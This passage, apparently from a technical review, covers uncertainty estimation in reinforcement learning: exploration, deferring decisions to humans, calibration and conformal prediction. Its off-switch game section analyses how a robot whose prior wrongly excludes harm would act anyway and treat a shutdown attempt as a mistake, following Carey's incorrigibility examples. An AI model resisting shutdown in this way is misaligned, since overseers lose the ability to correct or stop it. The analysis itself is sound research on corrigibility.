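The variances can still be too small because, as Janz and colleagues acknowledge, their agent treats its estimates of the transition probabilities as exact. In the earlier example with known rewards and two unknown probabilities, the method would give a variance of zero once it had learned the rewards, although the correct variance is 15.7.

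They also prove that posterior sampling can work without correct variances. An agent's choices depend only on which action has the highest value in each draw. Multiplying every value in every draw by three would make the variances nine times as large without changing the agent's behavior.

In the ten-state example, optimism works even if the dependence between states is ignored. The correct action gets a positive bonus in every state and the wrong one gets none, so the agent makes all ten correct choices. The same variances can therefore be adequate for one exploration rule and useless for another.

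### Results on Atari games

In 2018, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested their method on 57 Atari games. They started from DQN, a neural-network agent that learns to play from the screen image and explores by occasionally taking a random action. They replaced the random actions with posterior sampling, using variances from a small additional network. Each agent played 200 million frames of each game, with three random seeds.

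The median score across games, as a percentage of an expert human's score, was 79% for DQN and 95% for the new method. A version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time reached a median of 126% and exceeded the human score in 35 games, compared with 21 for DQN. An agent that added the local uncertainty to its rewards as a bonus had a median of 77%, so the benefit seems to depend on how the agent uses the uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the new method a heuristic because Atari games violate the assumptions behind their equation.

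Janz and colleagues later compared several agents on 49 of the games. A score of 1 is human level.

| Agent | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 2.09 | 38 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1.60 | 33 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 1.07 | 25 |
| DQN with random exploration | 1.00 | 24 |

Successor Uncertainties beat the agent based on the uncertainty Bellman equation in 43 Atari games. This fits the theory, but Atari scores don't measure exploration alone, since many of the games give frequent rewards that an agent can find by acting randomly. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, Successor Uncertainties scored 0 and the other agent scored 499. The agents also learn values differently, which affects their scores even when exploration is easy.

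### Does a more accurate variance explore better?

Small environments allow a closer comparison because the agents can share everything except the variance estimate. Luis and colleagues compared three optimistic agents that differed only in this estimate. One used their exact uncertainty equation, another used the earlier upper bound, and the third directly used the variance across five sampled environments. The comparison also included posterior sampling.

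In DeepSea, a grid with up to 40 rows, the agent moves down one row per step and must go right every time to find the only reward. Each move to the right carries a small penalty. With 40 rows, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion episodes. Over 1,000 episodes and five seeds, the agent using the exact equation had the lowest regret, which is the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. All three optimistic agents learned faster than posterior sampling.

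However, the agents in this test did not use the ordinary posterior. To speed up learning, Luis and colleagues counted every observed transition L times, where L is the number of rows. Once the data outweigh the prior, this reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about √L, or 6.3 for the largest grid. Counting this way makes sense for exploring DeepSea, where transitions are deterministic and can each be learned from one observation, but the resulting belief no longer follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. When they doubled or tripled λ, regret increased for all the optimistic agents, so a larger bonus made exploration worse.

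The second environment has seven connected rooms with a large reward in the rightmost one, and the agent's moves sometimes fail. Over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds, the exact equation again had the lowest regret. The direct variance did much worse. Luis and colleagues attribute this to its larger estimates, which the agent needed more episodes to reduce.

The smaller estimates were not necessarily more accurate. An agent can return to the same place in these rooms, which violates an assumption of the exact equation but not of the direct variance. In the earlier loop example, the equation gave 5.26 when the correct variance was 100. The agent that explored best may therefore have had the less accurate variance, though this isn't certain because a variance from only five samples is also very noisy.

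The tests in continuous environments used five neural-network models and five critics. In one task, an agent had to swing up a pendulum, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for using the motor. An agent without directed exploration learned to do nothing. The exact equation gave the most reliable results across three levels of noise. But an agent that averaged its critics, without any bonus for uncertainty, performed competitively on this task and on three walking and running tasks. Luis and colleagues say they can't make broad claims from these results.

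They also plotted both uncertainty estimates during one pendulum run. In the first episode, the standard deviations ranged from about 1.5 to 3.4 with the uncertainty equation and from about 6 to 35 with the direct variance. Both were meant to estimate the same quantity, so at least one was far off. We can't tell which one from the returns, and the comparison didn't include measured errors.

### Exploration with neural critics in 2026

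Diaz-Bone and colleagues built an optimistic agent, DEVOTE, on the separated critic described earlier. It has one policy that maximises the estimated value and another that maximises the estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. Only the second policy acts in the environment. They compared DEVOTE with four agents that share its basic learning algorithm:

- one that explores only through random variation in its actions
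- one that rewards novelty, using random network distillation
- one that picks a member of an ensemble for each episode, as in posterior sampling
- one that rewards uncertainty in a learned model of the environment

Three of the five environments had no reward, and the score in these was the share of the environment that the agent visited. Over five seeds, DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze than any other agent and reached a wider range of velocities with a simulated cheetah. In DeepSea, it matched the best of the others. The remaining two tasks had rewards that helped the agent learn a useful skill but led it to a dead end. For example, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall and had to discover a detour. DEVOTE earned the highest return in both tasks.

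This is good evidence that a value-based uncertainty signal can guide exploration in fairly complex tasks. It does not show that optimism is better than posterior sampling, because the sampling agent used small random networks as prior functions, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues had themselves found that the spread of ensembles with such priors can collapse between clusters of data.

Some of the improvement also came from partially resetting network weights, rather than from better uncertainty estimates. The uncertain regions move as the agent explores, and a network that has trained for a long time may fail to adapt. DEVOTE therefore moves the weights of its exploration policy, and of the network that propagates uncertainty, halfway towards new random values every 250,000 steps. In the spiral maze, these resets mattered more than any other component. In a simpler U-shaped maze, an agent without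 resets explored one arm and then stopped, although the other arm was still unfamiliar.

DEVOTE propagates uncertainty by adding up the absolute values of the deviations that remain where the data haven't cancelled the prior function. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that this gave better coverage in the spiral maze and the cheetah task than adding up the signed deviations.

The signed and absolute sums can differ greatly in size. Suppose a path leads through 100 states whose deviations are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.1. Without discounting, the signed sum has a standard deviation of 1.0 because most of the deviations cancel, while the absolute values add up to 8.0 on average. If the signed version were a correct posterior standard deviation, the absolute version, which explores better, would be eight times too large. It would also exaggerate the uncertainty of long paths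 more than that of short ones, a flaw O'Donoghue and colleagues criticised in older exploration bonuses. An agent whose only goal is to reach new places may benefit from this exaggeration.

### Choosing which experiences to learn from

An agent can also use uncertainty to decide which stored transitions to train on. The usual method, prioritised replay, favours transitions with large prediction errors. But a random reward causes large errors even when the agent already knows the reward's average, so the agent keeps replaying transitions from which it can learn little.

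Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead rank transitions by how much the agent could learn from them. If the belief about a value has variance E and a single observation has noise variance A, one observation reduces the variance of the belief to EA/(E + A). The resulting reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is

½ log(1 + E/A)

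For example, suppose two transitions both have E = 1 but have noise variances of 0.1 and 10. Their priorities are 1.20 and 0.05, respectively. An agent that used the epistemic variance alone would give them equal priority, and Carrasco-Davis and colleagues report that this approach did not give satisfactory results in practice.

The first test of the rule used five actions that were all worth 2, with noise standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Ranking by prediction error led the agent to train too often on the noisiest actions. Ranking by information gain reduced the true error about as well as ranking by distance from the true value, which a real agent doesn't know. On 57 Atari games with three seeds, information gain also gave a higher median score than prediction error, even when both agents used the same ensemble of ten.

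E is the ensemble's variance plus the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the training target. The distance is included because critics can agree and still be wrong. The method's success therefore supports combining disagreement with observed error, not using disagreement alone. The priority depends only on the ratio of E to A, so the agent would train on the same transitions if both were 100 times too large.

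### From good exploration to good calibration

Successful exploration is some evidence that an agent's uncertainty is about right, because exploration depends on how uncertain the agent is about one action relative to another. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed this dependence using their earlier example, the choice between a single reward and an equally uncertain chain of ten. They made the single reward worth 1 on average and the whole chain worth 0. Over 500 seeds, an agent whose bonus added up standard deviations took much longer to settle on the better action than one with the correct variances, even though they had tuned the size of the bonus.

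In *Context-Dependent Upper-Confidence Bounds for Directed Exploration*, Kumaraswamy, Schlegel and colleagues (2018) also found that relative sizes matter. Their agent explored significantly worse when it assumed the same noise level everywhere than when it estimated the noise separately for different states and actions.

Tuning λ for performance hides any error in the overall scale of the standard deviations, because an optimistic agent uses only the product λσ. If its standard deviations are ten times too large and λ is a tenth as large, it behaves the same. The noise in the Atari agent of O'Donoghue and colleagues has a similar multiplier. By their bound, this multiplier should be at least as large as the highest possible value, which is at least 1 because DQN counts any gain in score as a reward of 1. But the tuned multiplier was 0.01. They raised it to 0.016 for Montezuma's Revenge because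 the game is harder to explore, not because they had found larger errors in the value estimates.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues kept the multiplier at 1 in every environment, but this doesn't test the scale of the uncertainty either. DEVOTE divides its value estimates by their typical range before it adds the uncertainty, whose size comes from the prior function. If a designer expressed large rewards in cents instead of dollars, a posterior standard deviation should become 100 times larger, but DEVOTE's uncertainty would stay the same.

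The theory of optimism doesn't require calibration. Kumaraswamy and colleagues give three conditions under which an optimistic agent converges to the best policy. The value estimates must converge to the correct values, the bonus must shrink to zero, and the estimates plus the bonus must stay at or above the best achievable values on average. A bonus that is always ten times too large can satisfy all three. Their 90% upper bound adds 3.3 standard deviations so that it holds for any distribution of errors, though 1.3 would be enough if the errors were normally distributed.

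Such overestimates do limited harm because they lead the agent to collect the data that correct them. Suppose action A is known to be worth 1, while action B is worth 0 and has returns with a standard deviation of 1. An optimistic agent with λ = 1 and almost no prior information keeps trying B until the standard deviation of its value estimate for B falls below about 1. With correct uncertainties, this takes about one try. If they are three times too large, it takes about nine tries, and if they are ten times too large, about 100. The agent loses some reward, but it ends up choosing A and has an accurate estimate of B.

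Underestimates are not corrected this way. If B is worth 2, an agent with correct uncertainties abandons it after an unlucky first try in 2.3% of cases, while an agent whose uncertainties are three times too small does so in 9.1%. When this happens, the second agent collects no more data on B, so its estimate stays wrong and its stated uncertainty stays too small. Its exploration may still look good on average, since it gives B at least a second try in the other 91% of cases.

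## Can the variance tell an agent when to hand a decision to a human?

Deferral means handing a decision to a human or a fallback controller instead of acting. In several trials, agents that deferred when uncertain did better than agents that never deferred. But the benefit of deferring also depends on how much the decision matters and whether the human would decide better, and the variance measures neither. In most of the trials, another program stood in for the human. Much of the recent work also measures uncertainty about actions instead of values.

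### When asking is worth the cost

An agent should ask if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. If the human knows the true values, this gain is the value of perfect information, which some agents also use to explore. In a choice between two actions, it depends on how far apart the estimates are and on the standard deviation s of the difference between the true values:

s² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

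Here σ_A and σ_B are the posterior standard deviations of the two values, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table gives the expected gain for normally distributed beliefs.

| Estimates | Standard deviation of each | Correlation | s | Expected gain | Ask at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 4 | 0 | 5.7 | 1.79 | yes |
| 10 and 9 | 4 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.15 | no |
| 10 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 5.7 | 0.09 | no |
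| 10 and 10 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.13 | yes |

With estimates of 10 and 9, asking a human is worthwhile if the errors are independent but not if they are strongly correlated, because correlated errors leave less doubt about which action is better. The variances are the same in both cases. No threshold on the variance gives the right answer in all four cases, because an agent that asks when the standard deviations are 2 would also ask whenever they are 4, including the two cases where asking isn't worthwhile.

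Most agents use a threshold anyway, because the full rule requires knowing the correlations between errors and expressing the cost in the same units as the reward. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learner that uses its uncertainty to decide when to consult a teacher, but notes that this decision could be based on the value of information instead.

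The gain is smaller if the human makes mistakes. Take the case with estimates of 10 and 9 and independent errors, and suppose the human picks the worse action with probability ε, however much worse it is. Such a mistake costs 2.79 on average compared with the agent's own choice, so the expected gain is

1.79(1 − ε) − 2.79ε

With a penalty of 1 for asking, asking isn't worthwhile if the human is wrong more than 17% of the time. If the human is wrong more than 39% of the time, following the advice does harm even with no penalty for asking.

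### Asking for advice during training

Advice can also help an agent learn, so during training it may be useful beyond the current decision. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a network five outputs that each estimate the value of every action. The agent calculates the variance of the five estimates for each action, averages it over the actions, and asks a demonstrator for advice when the average exceeds a fixed threshold. This average ignores correlations between the actions' errors. If each action's value had a standard deviation of 4, the average would be 16 whether the correlation made asking worth 1.79 or 0.15.

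This agent was compared with one that received no advice, one that received it at random times, and one that used importance advising. In importance advising, the demonstrator helps the learner when it sees a large difference in value between the best and worst actions. That difference measures only what is at stake, and the variance measures only what the learner already knows, so the rule for asking needs both.

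In a grid world with holes to avoid, the demonstrator was an optimal policy that could provide up to 700 steps of advice. Over 200 repetitions, the agent that asked when uncertain did as well as the one with importance advising while using less advice, and did better than the other two. In the video game Pong, the demonstrator was a previously trained agent, and the agent that asked when uncertain outperformed all three alternatives over 20 repetitions. The comparison with random timing shows that the timing helped, and not only the demonstrator's skill.

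The threshold for asking is hard to transfer to other tasks or methods. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, tested three sources of uncertainty with the same rule for asking: an ensemble, dropout, and a network that estimates the noise in its own training targets. The thresholds for four simple control tasks were 0.05, 0.3, 0.7 and 16. In a pole-balancing task, all three agents had the same threshold and a budget of 2,000 pieces of advice. After 30 episodes, the dropout agent had used the whole budget, the agent with the noise-estimating network had used 262, and the ensemble agent had used about one.

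The noise-estimating network gave significantly better results than the other methods on two of the four tasks, even though it measures mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Nuttall also compared the three methods' intervals for the value of the starting state with the returns of 100 runs. None of the methods was well calibrated, and most of the intervals were too narrow. (Even a correct interval for the value would look too narrow if the returns weren't averaged.) In a spacecraft-landing task, the noise-estimating network had a calibration error of 5.66, compared with 1.11 for the ensemble, yet its agent learned about as well or better. An agent's success at seeking advice is therefore weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, especially if the designer has tuned the threshold.

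To avoid such tuning, Nuttall proposed comparing the agent's current uncertainty with its recent uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a simulated car crossing intersections without traffic lights. The agent consults a rule-based driver if either of two signals exceeds a set percentile of that signal's recent values. The first signal is disagreement among ensemble members about the average of the worst returns. The second is the spread of the predicted returns in the lower tail, which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

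The table shows how often the trained agents crossed successfully without help, averaged over three training runs with three evaluations each. The budget is the share of training steps during which the agent could receive advice.

| Advice during training | Success at 75% of maximum traffic | Success at maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step at a time, budget 50% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
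| Five steps at a time, budget 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps at a time, budget 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Advice helped when it lasted five steps, the agent then had to drive alone for at least five steps, and the budget wasn't too large. Advice for a single step didn't help, probably because the agent learns too little about a manoeuvre from one corrected action. The standard deviations were 3 to 7 percentage points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Abouelazm and colleagues didn't test advice at random times, so the improvement may come from seeing an expert drive rather than from asking at the right moments.

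### Asking when returns vary widely

*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a robot request help according to the variance of its return. The robot learns two quantities for each state and action: the expected return Q and the expected squared return M. Squaring the return and averaging gives a recursion for M much like the Bellman equation:

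M(s, a) = E[r² + 2γrQ(s′, a′) + γ²M(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. The variance of the return is M − Q². If M and Q are correct, this variance is purely aleatoric. Errors in both estimates distort it during learning, but even then it isn't the posterior variance of the value.

The difference matters because some randomness is beyond the human's control too. A fair bet that pays 0 or 10 has a standard deviation of 5 however well the agent knows the odds, and a human can't improve the decision without foreseeing the outcome.

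But the human may see something that the agent can't. In the earlier example, two states look identical to the agent, and one action always returns 0 in one state and 10 in the other. After 10,000 visits, the agent estimates this action's value at 5, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.05. If there is also a safe action worth exactly 6, the agent always takes it and calculates that asking is worth practically nothing. A human who can tell the states apart would get 10 half of the time and 6 otherwise, for an average of 8, so asking is actually worth 2.

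The variance of the return is 25 both here and for the fair bet, so an agent that used it to decide when to ask a human would ask in both cases, though the human could help in only one. An agent that used the posterior variance would ask in neither. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs to know what the human can see.

### Automated driving with a fallback

Two studies from 2020 tested a signal that is closer to the posterior variance of a value. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an agent to drive a simulated truck on a one-way highway. The agent had ten critics with prior functions, each trained on its own random half of the data. For each action, it computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten values divided by their mean. It ruled out actions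 with a coefficient above 0.02, and if no actions remained, it braked hard in its lane.

Training had included only moving traffic, so the researchers tested the truck with a stationary vehicle 300 metres ahead. An ordinary agent with a single critic braked too late and crashed. Keeping the same speed had the highest mean value across the ten critics, and this too would have led to a collision. But the ratio exceeded the threshold as soon as the obstacle came within the sensors' 200-metre range, and the truck stopped in time. In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second in the next lane. The ratio was above 0.025 for changing lanes but about 0.015 for slowing down gently, so the truck slowed down and changed lanes later.

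These are individual situations, so they don't show how often the method works. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) tested it more systematically on 100 simulated crossings. In ordinary traffic, the ratio for the chosen action averaged about 0.04, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. The fallback then prevented all the collisions the trained agent still caused. In training, the other cars had driven at 8 to 12 metres per second. When the researchers raised their speed to as much as 20, the fallback prevented most collisions.

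This is good evidence that disagreement between critics can signal danger, but the result is hard to interpret. The fallback could brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, while the agent's own actions were limited to 5, so some of the improvement may come from stronger braking. The study also didn't compare the fallback with braking equally often at random or by a simple rule based on the other cars' speed.

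The ratio responds to low values as well as to uncertainty. In this task, a successful crossing earned 1 and a collision −1. If the critics' values for an action have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is 0.11 and the agent may take the action. If the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, the ratio is 0.5 and the agent rejects the action, even though the critics agree more closely. Rejecting it may be useful, since a value near zero means a crash is likely, but the ratio isn't a measure of the estimate's accuracy.

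### Robot policies that hand over unfamiliar tasks

Many robots now run on vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such a policy need not estimate values, so its uncertainty has to be measured another way. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's internal features to calculate how far an observation is from the training demonstrations. The formula is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, but applied to the policy's inputs instead of to values, and again a bad outcome can't raise it.

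The test of the signal used 500 starting situations from ten simulated household tasks. The robot handed the most uncertain situations to a stronger policy, which succeeded in about 80% of runs. The robot's own policy succeeded in 24% of runs after initial training on only three of the tasks, and in about half after more demonstrations.

If the robot's success probability in situation i is pᵢ and the stronger policy's is sᵢ, handing over that situation raises the probability of success by sᵢ − pᵢ. Keller and colleagues therefore scored each signal by how much it improved overall success, on a scale where 0 is random handover and 1 is the best order in hindsight. The two versions of their signal scored 0.50 and 0.51, compared with 0.48 for disagreement between two separately trained policies.

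But ranking tasks by the number of demonstrations the robot had seen scored 0.52. The signals therefore mostly identified tasks with little training data. When the robot had to choose among situations within the same task, no signal scored above 0.11. Even with the best signal, the robot had to hand over 70% of situations to stay within two percentage points of the stronger policy's success rate.

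Keller and colleagues then changed the camera images, instructions and other inputs, and used a supervisor trained on the same kinds of changes. The within-task score of their better version rose to 0.46, compared with 0.40 for disagreement between policies. Handing over helped much more under some changes than others. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of runs and the robot in none. Moderate image noise harmed neither, and moving the camera harmed both about equally. When something partly hid the target object, the supervisor did nine percentage points worse than the robot.

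A signal of unfamiliarity can't distinguish these cases, because the benefit of handing over depends on the supervisor's policy as well as the agent's. The agent would also have to estimate how well the supervisor performs. The robot in the study handed over control before it started moving, which is easier than giving control to a person halfway through a task.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses actions by writing text, for example to operate software or navigate a simulated house. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small, cheap model with a larger one. The small model reasons about the situation and writes an action. If its uncertainty about the words of that action exceeds a threshold, the large model chooses the action instead.

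One of their measures is token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. It measures uncertainty about what to write, which can differ greatly from uncertainty about values. If two doors both lead to the goal, the model may give each a probability of one half, even though the choice doesn't matter. The model may also give a probability of 99% to an action that ruins the task.

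Piatrashyn and colleagues had another language model judge 2,411 steps, and it labeled 856 incorrect. The average entropy of the action's words identified the incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.71, while the average entropy of the preceding reasoning had an AUROC of 0.60. If the scores of correct and incorrect steps are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.71 means that deferring the most uncertain 15% of steps would catch only about 27% of the incorrect ones.

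Deferring about 15% of decisions to a large model was enough for small models to match its results. On 400 household tasks, one small model succeeded in 68% alone and the large model in 78%. Deferral based on perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own words are under its predictions, raised the small model's success rate to 81%. Random deferral with the same target number of calls to the large model raised it to 77%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the large model at all, and the added benefit of choosing uncertain steps is within the margin of error.

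In longer tasks, an agent also has to judge whether it is still on track to succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested this ability in four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

Lin and colleagues point out that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee it for the whole task. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole task succeeds 35% of the time when the steps are independent and 90% when they all succeed or fail together. They argue that a decision to intervene should depend on whether intervening now would change the outcome, rather than on how likely the task is to fail. An agent gains nothing by asking for help with a task that would fail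 even with help. The gain from asking differs from the variance in the same way.

### The off-switch game

The trials leave open whether an agent would want to defer if nobody had programmed it to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) address this in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let U be what the action is worth to the human, with zero for being switched off. The robot is unsure about U, while the human knows it and chooses rationally. The robot's options are then worth

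- E[U] if it acts at once
- 0 if it switches itself off
- E[max(U, 0)] if it waits

Waiting is never worse than the other options, because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For a normal belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 4, acting has an expected value of 1 and waiting has an expected value of 2.15. If the standard deviation is 0.5, waiting adds only 0.004, so even a small delay could make the robot act without waiting. If the robot is certain about U, a human who sometimes makes mistakes can only reduce the expected value.

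The uncertainty in this argument is about what the human wants. The posterior variance of a value usually takes the reward as given, so it doesn't give an agent the same incentive to defer. The online shop's agent from the earlier example has no incentive to check with a human whether clicks are worth pursuing. For the argument to apply, the agent would also have to be uncertain about the reward.

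A wrong prior can remove the incentive even when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the robot believes that U lies somewhere between 1 and 9, with every value equally likely. The standard deviation is 2.3, but waiting gains nothing because the robot has ruled out that the action could be harmful. If U is really −5, the robot acts anyway. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot has to interpret this as a mistake, since none of its hypotheses gives the human a good reason to stop it. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs examples in which errors in the robot's model of the reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot tries to serve a human whose goals it has to learn.)

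The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are reasonable, so this objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does mean that the off-switch game provides little protection against a designer's mistakes, which are one of the main reasons to want an off switch.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) take a different approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent considers many possible environments and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It doesn't calculate a variance. It does the following instead:

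1. It collects the most probable environments until their total probability exceeds a level β, which the designer sets.
2. It judges each policy by its lowest value in any of these environments, and finds the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It defers to a mentor, such as a human, if the mentor seems likely to do better than this worst case.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent probably won't cause any kind of event that has never happened before, even if the designers couldn't have specified which events to avoid. This second guarantee is much stronger than any that a variance threshold offers.

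The guarantees also depend on the prior. They require β to be high enough to keep the true environment in the collection the agent considers. An unlucky series of observations can make the true environment look improbable, but the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. If its prior probability is 0.001 and the designer accepts a 1% risk of excluding it, β must therefore be at least 0.99999. If its prior probability is zero, no value of β will include it.

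A high β makes the agent ask more often, because almost any action will look bad in at least one environment in a large collection. The theorem guarantees that requests eventually become rare, but not that a human could handle them in the meantime. Comparing all policies across so many environments is also infeasible in most realistic problems, so the agent is an idealisation.

### Why deferral demands more than exploration

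An exploring agent can use uncertainties that are wrong by a constant factor, because the designer tunes the size of the exploration bonus. When an agent decides whether to ask a human, the scale of the uncertainties matters, because the agent compares the expected gain from asking with its cost. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 10 and 9, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 4. Asking is then worth 1.79. If the agent underestimates the standard deviation by a factor of three, it calculates a gain of 0.36 and doesn't ask at a cost of 1. If it overestimates the standard deviation by the same factor, it calculates a gain of 6.3 and asks even at a cost of 6.

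A designer can tune the threshold on past decisions to compensate for a constant error in the scale of the uncertainty. This works only while the relationship between uncertainty and error stays the same, which is hardest to rely on in unfamiliar situations. Setting the threshold as a percentile avoids the scale problem but largely fixes how often the agent asks. For example, an agent that asks in the most uncertain 10% of recent situations will ask about one time in ten even if it has mastered the task. If it suddenly enters a completely unfamiliar region, it will ask often at first, but once most of its recent situations are highly uncertain, it will go back to asking about one time in ten.

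Deferral also gives the agent fewer chances to correct itself than exploration does. A deployed agent that overestimates its uncertainty keeps asking for help unless it learns from the answers. If it underestimates its uncertainty, for instance because all its critics share an error, it doesn't ask, and people may not notice the mistake until it has done harm. A trial that measures only how useful the requests were will miss these cases, so researchers also have to check the decisions the agent made without asking.

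The human's time is limited as well. The simulated car at the intersection made four decisions per second, so if the variance exceeded the threshold in only 1% of them, the car would send a request every 25 seconds on average. The truck on the highway was travelling at 25 metres per second when it detected the stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead. At its hardest braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needed 78 metres to stop, so a human would have had less than five seconds to understand the situation and respond. An automatic fallback is more practical for such decisions, if a safe one exists.

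Too many requests can also make the answers worse. Suppose that a human picks the worse action in 5% of cases when they have plenty of time, but in 20% when they are overloaded. In the example where perfect advice is worth 1.79, the human's advice is then worth 1.56 with plenty of time and 0.88 when overloaded. If each request carries a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile only while the human has enough time. An agent that overstates its uncertainty can therefore overload the human so much that even its necessary requests are no longer worthwhile.

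## Can the variance be corrected against observed returns?

If an agent's uncertainty estimates are wrong, a designer can measure the actual errors in rollouts and adjust the estimates to match. This can correct their average size and reveal some errors that the agent couldn't detect from its own estimates. But a correction that works on average may be wrong in a particular state, and it may stop working when the policy changes.

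### One factor for all states

The simplest correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same number. The designer measures the critic's errors against Monte Carlo values in states the critic hasn't trained on, then divides each error by the stated standard deviation. If the root mean square of these ratios is 3 instead of 1, the designer multiplies every standard deviation by 3.

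This completely repairs the earlier example in which every standard deviation was three times too small and only 42% of the 90% intervals contained the true value. It can also account for an error that all the critics share, because rollouts reveal it even though the critics' predictions don't. In the earlier example of five critics with a spread of 1 and a typical error of 3, tripling the spread gives about the right uncertainty, provided that the shared error is similar in size everywhere. (If it also has the same sign everywhere, it is better to subtract it from the estimates.)

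A single factor isn't enough when the ratios differ between states. Some methods detect gaps in the data but miss the error that noisy rewards cause. Suppose half of an agent's states are well visited but noisy, the other half are rarely visited, and the value errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 2 in both. The agent estimates this standard deviation as 0.5 in the noisy states and 2 in the others. For its 90% intervals to reach 90% coverage on average, both estimates have to be multiplied by 3.1, which makes them 1.55 and 6.2 when the correct value is 2.

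| States | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | After rescaling | Coverage after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.5 | 32% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Rarely visited | 2 | 90% | 6.2 | nearly 100% |
| Average | | 61% | | 90% |

The agent is still overconfident in the noisy states. In the rarely visited states, where its uncertainty was correct, the intervals are now three times too wide.

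Noise in the rollouts also distorts the factor. In the earlier example with 16 rollouts per state, the designer would multiply correct uncertainties by 1.41 and raise the coverage to 98%. Subtracting the noise variance of the averages avoids this, but even with 200 states and 3,200 rollouts in total, the factor has a standard error of about 10%. Rollouts can also be long. The frozen-policy tests by Diaz-Bone and colleagues needed up to 4.8 million simulated steps per task for reference values at 120 states.

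### Conformal prediction

Turning a standard deviation into a 90% interval normally requires an assumption about the shape of the errors. Conformal prediction takes the width of the interval directly from observed errors instead:

1. Set aside n calibration cases that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Calculate the absolute error of the prediction in each case.
3. Sort the errors and take the one with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
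4. For a new case, report the interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 90th smallest error. With fewer than nine, the required rank is higher than n, so the method can't give a finite interval.

The guarantee requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) explains that the probability that the new error is at most q is then between 90% and 90% plus 1/(n + 1), where the upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal. This is because, with 99 calibration cases for example, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it is at most q if its rank is 90 or lower. The guarantee holds even if the critic is poor, but the intervals are then wide.

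To make the interval width depend on the agent's uncertainty, the designer can divide each error by the stated standard deviation in step 2 and multiply q by the new case's standard deviation in step 4. In the table's example, q is then about 5.1, and the intervals are the same as after rescaling, with 80% coverage in noisy states and nearly 100% in the others. The plain version would do better here because the errors are equally large in both groups, so an interval of ±3.3 has 90% coverage in each. A poor uncertainty signal can therefore make conformal intervals less reliable in individual states, even though the average coverage is correct either way.

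### Intervals for returns over infinite horizons

Conformal prediction is easier to apply to returns than to values, because a designer can observe returns but has to estimate values. The resulting intervals include aleatoric uncertainty. If a critic's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the returns have a standard deviation of 4, a 90% interval extends 6.8 on either side of the estimate for the return, but only 1.6 for the value. If more data removed the critic's error completely, the 6.8 would fall only to 6.6.

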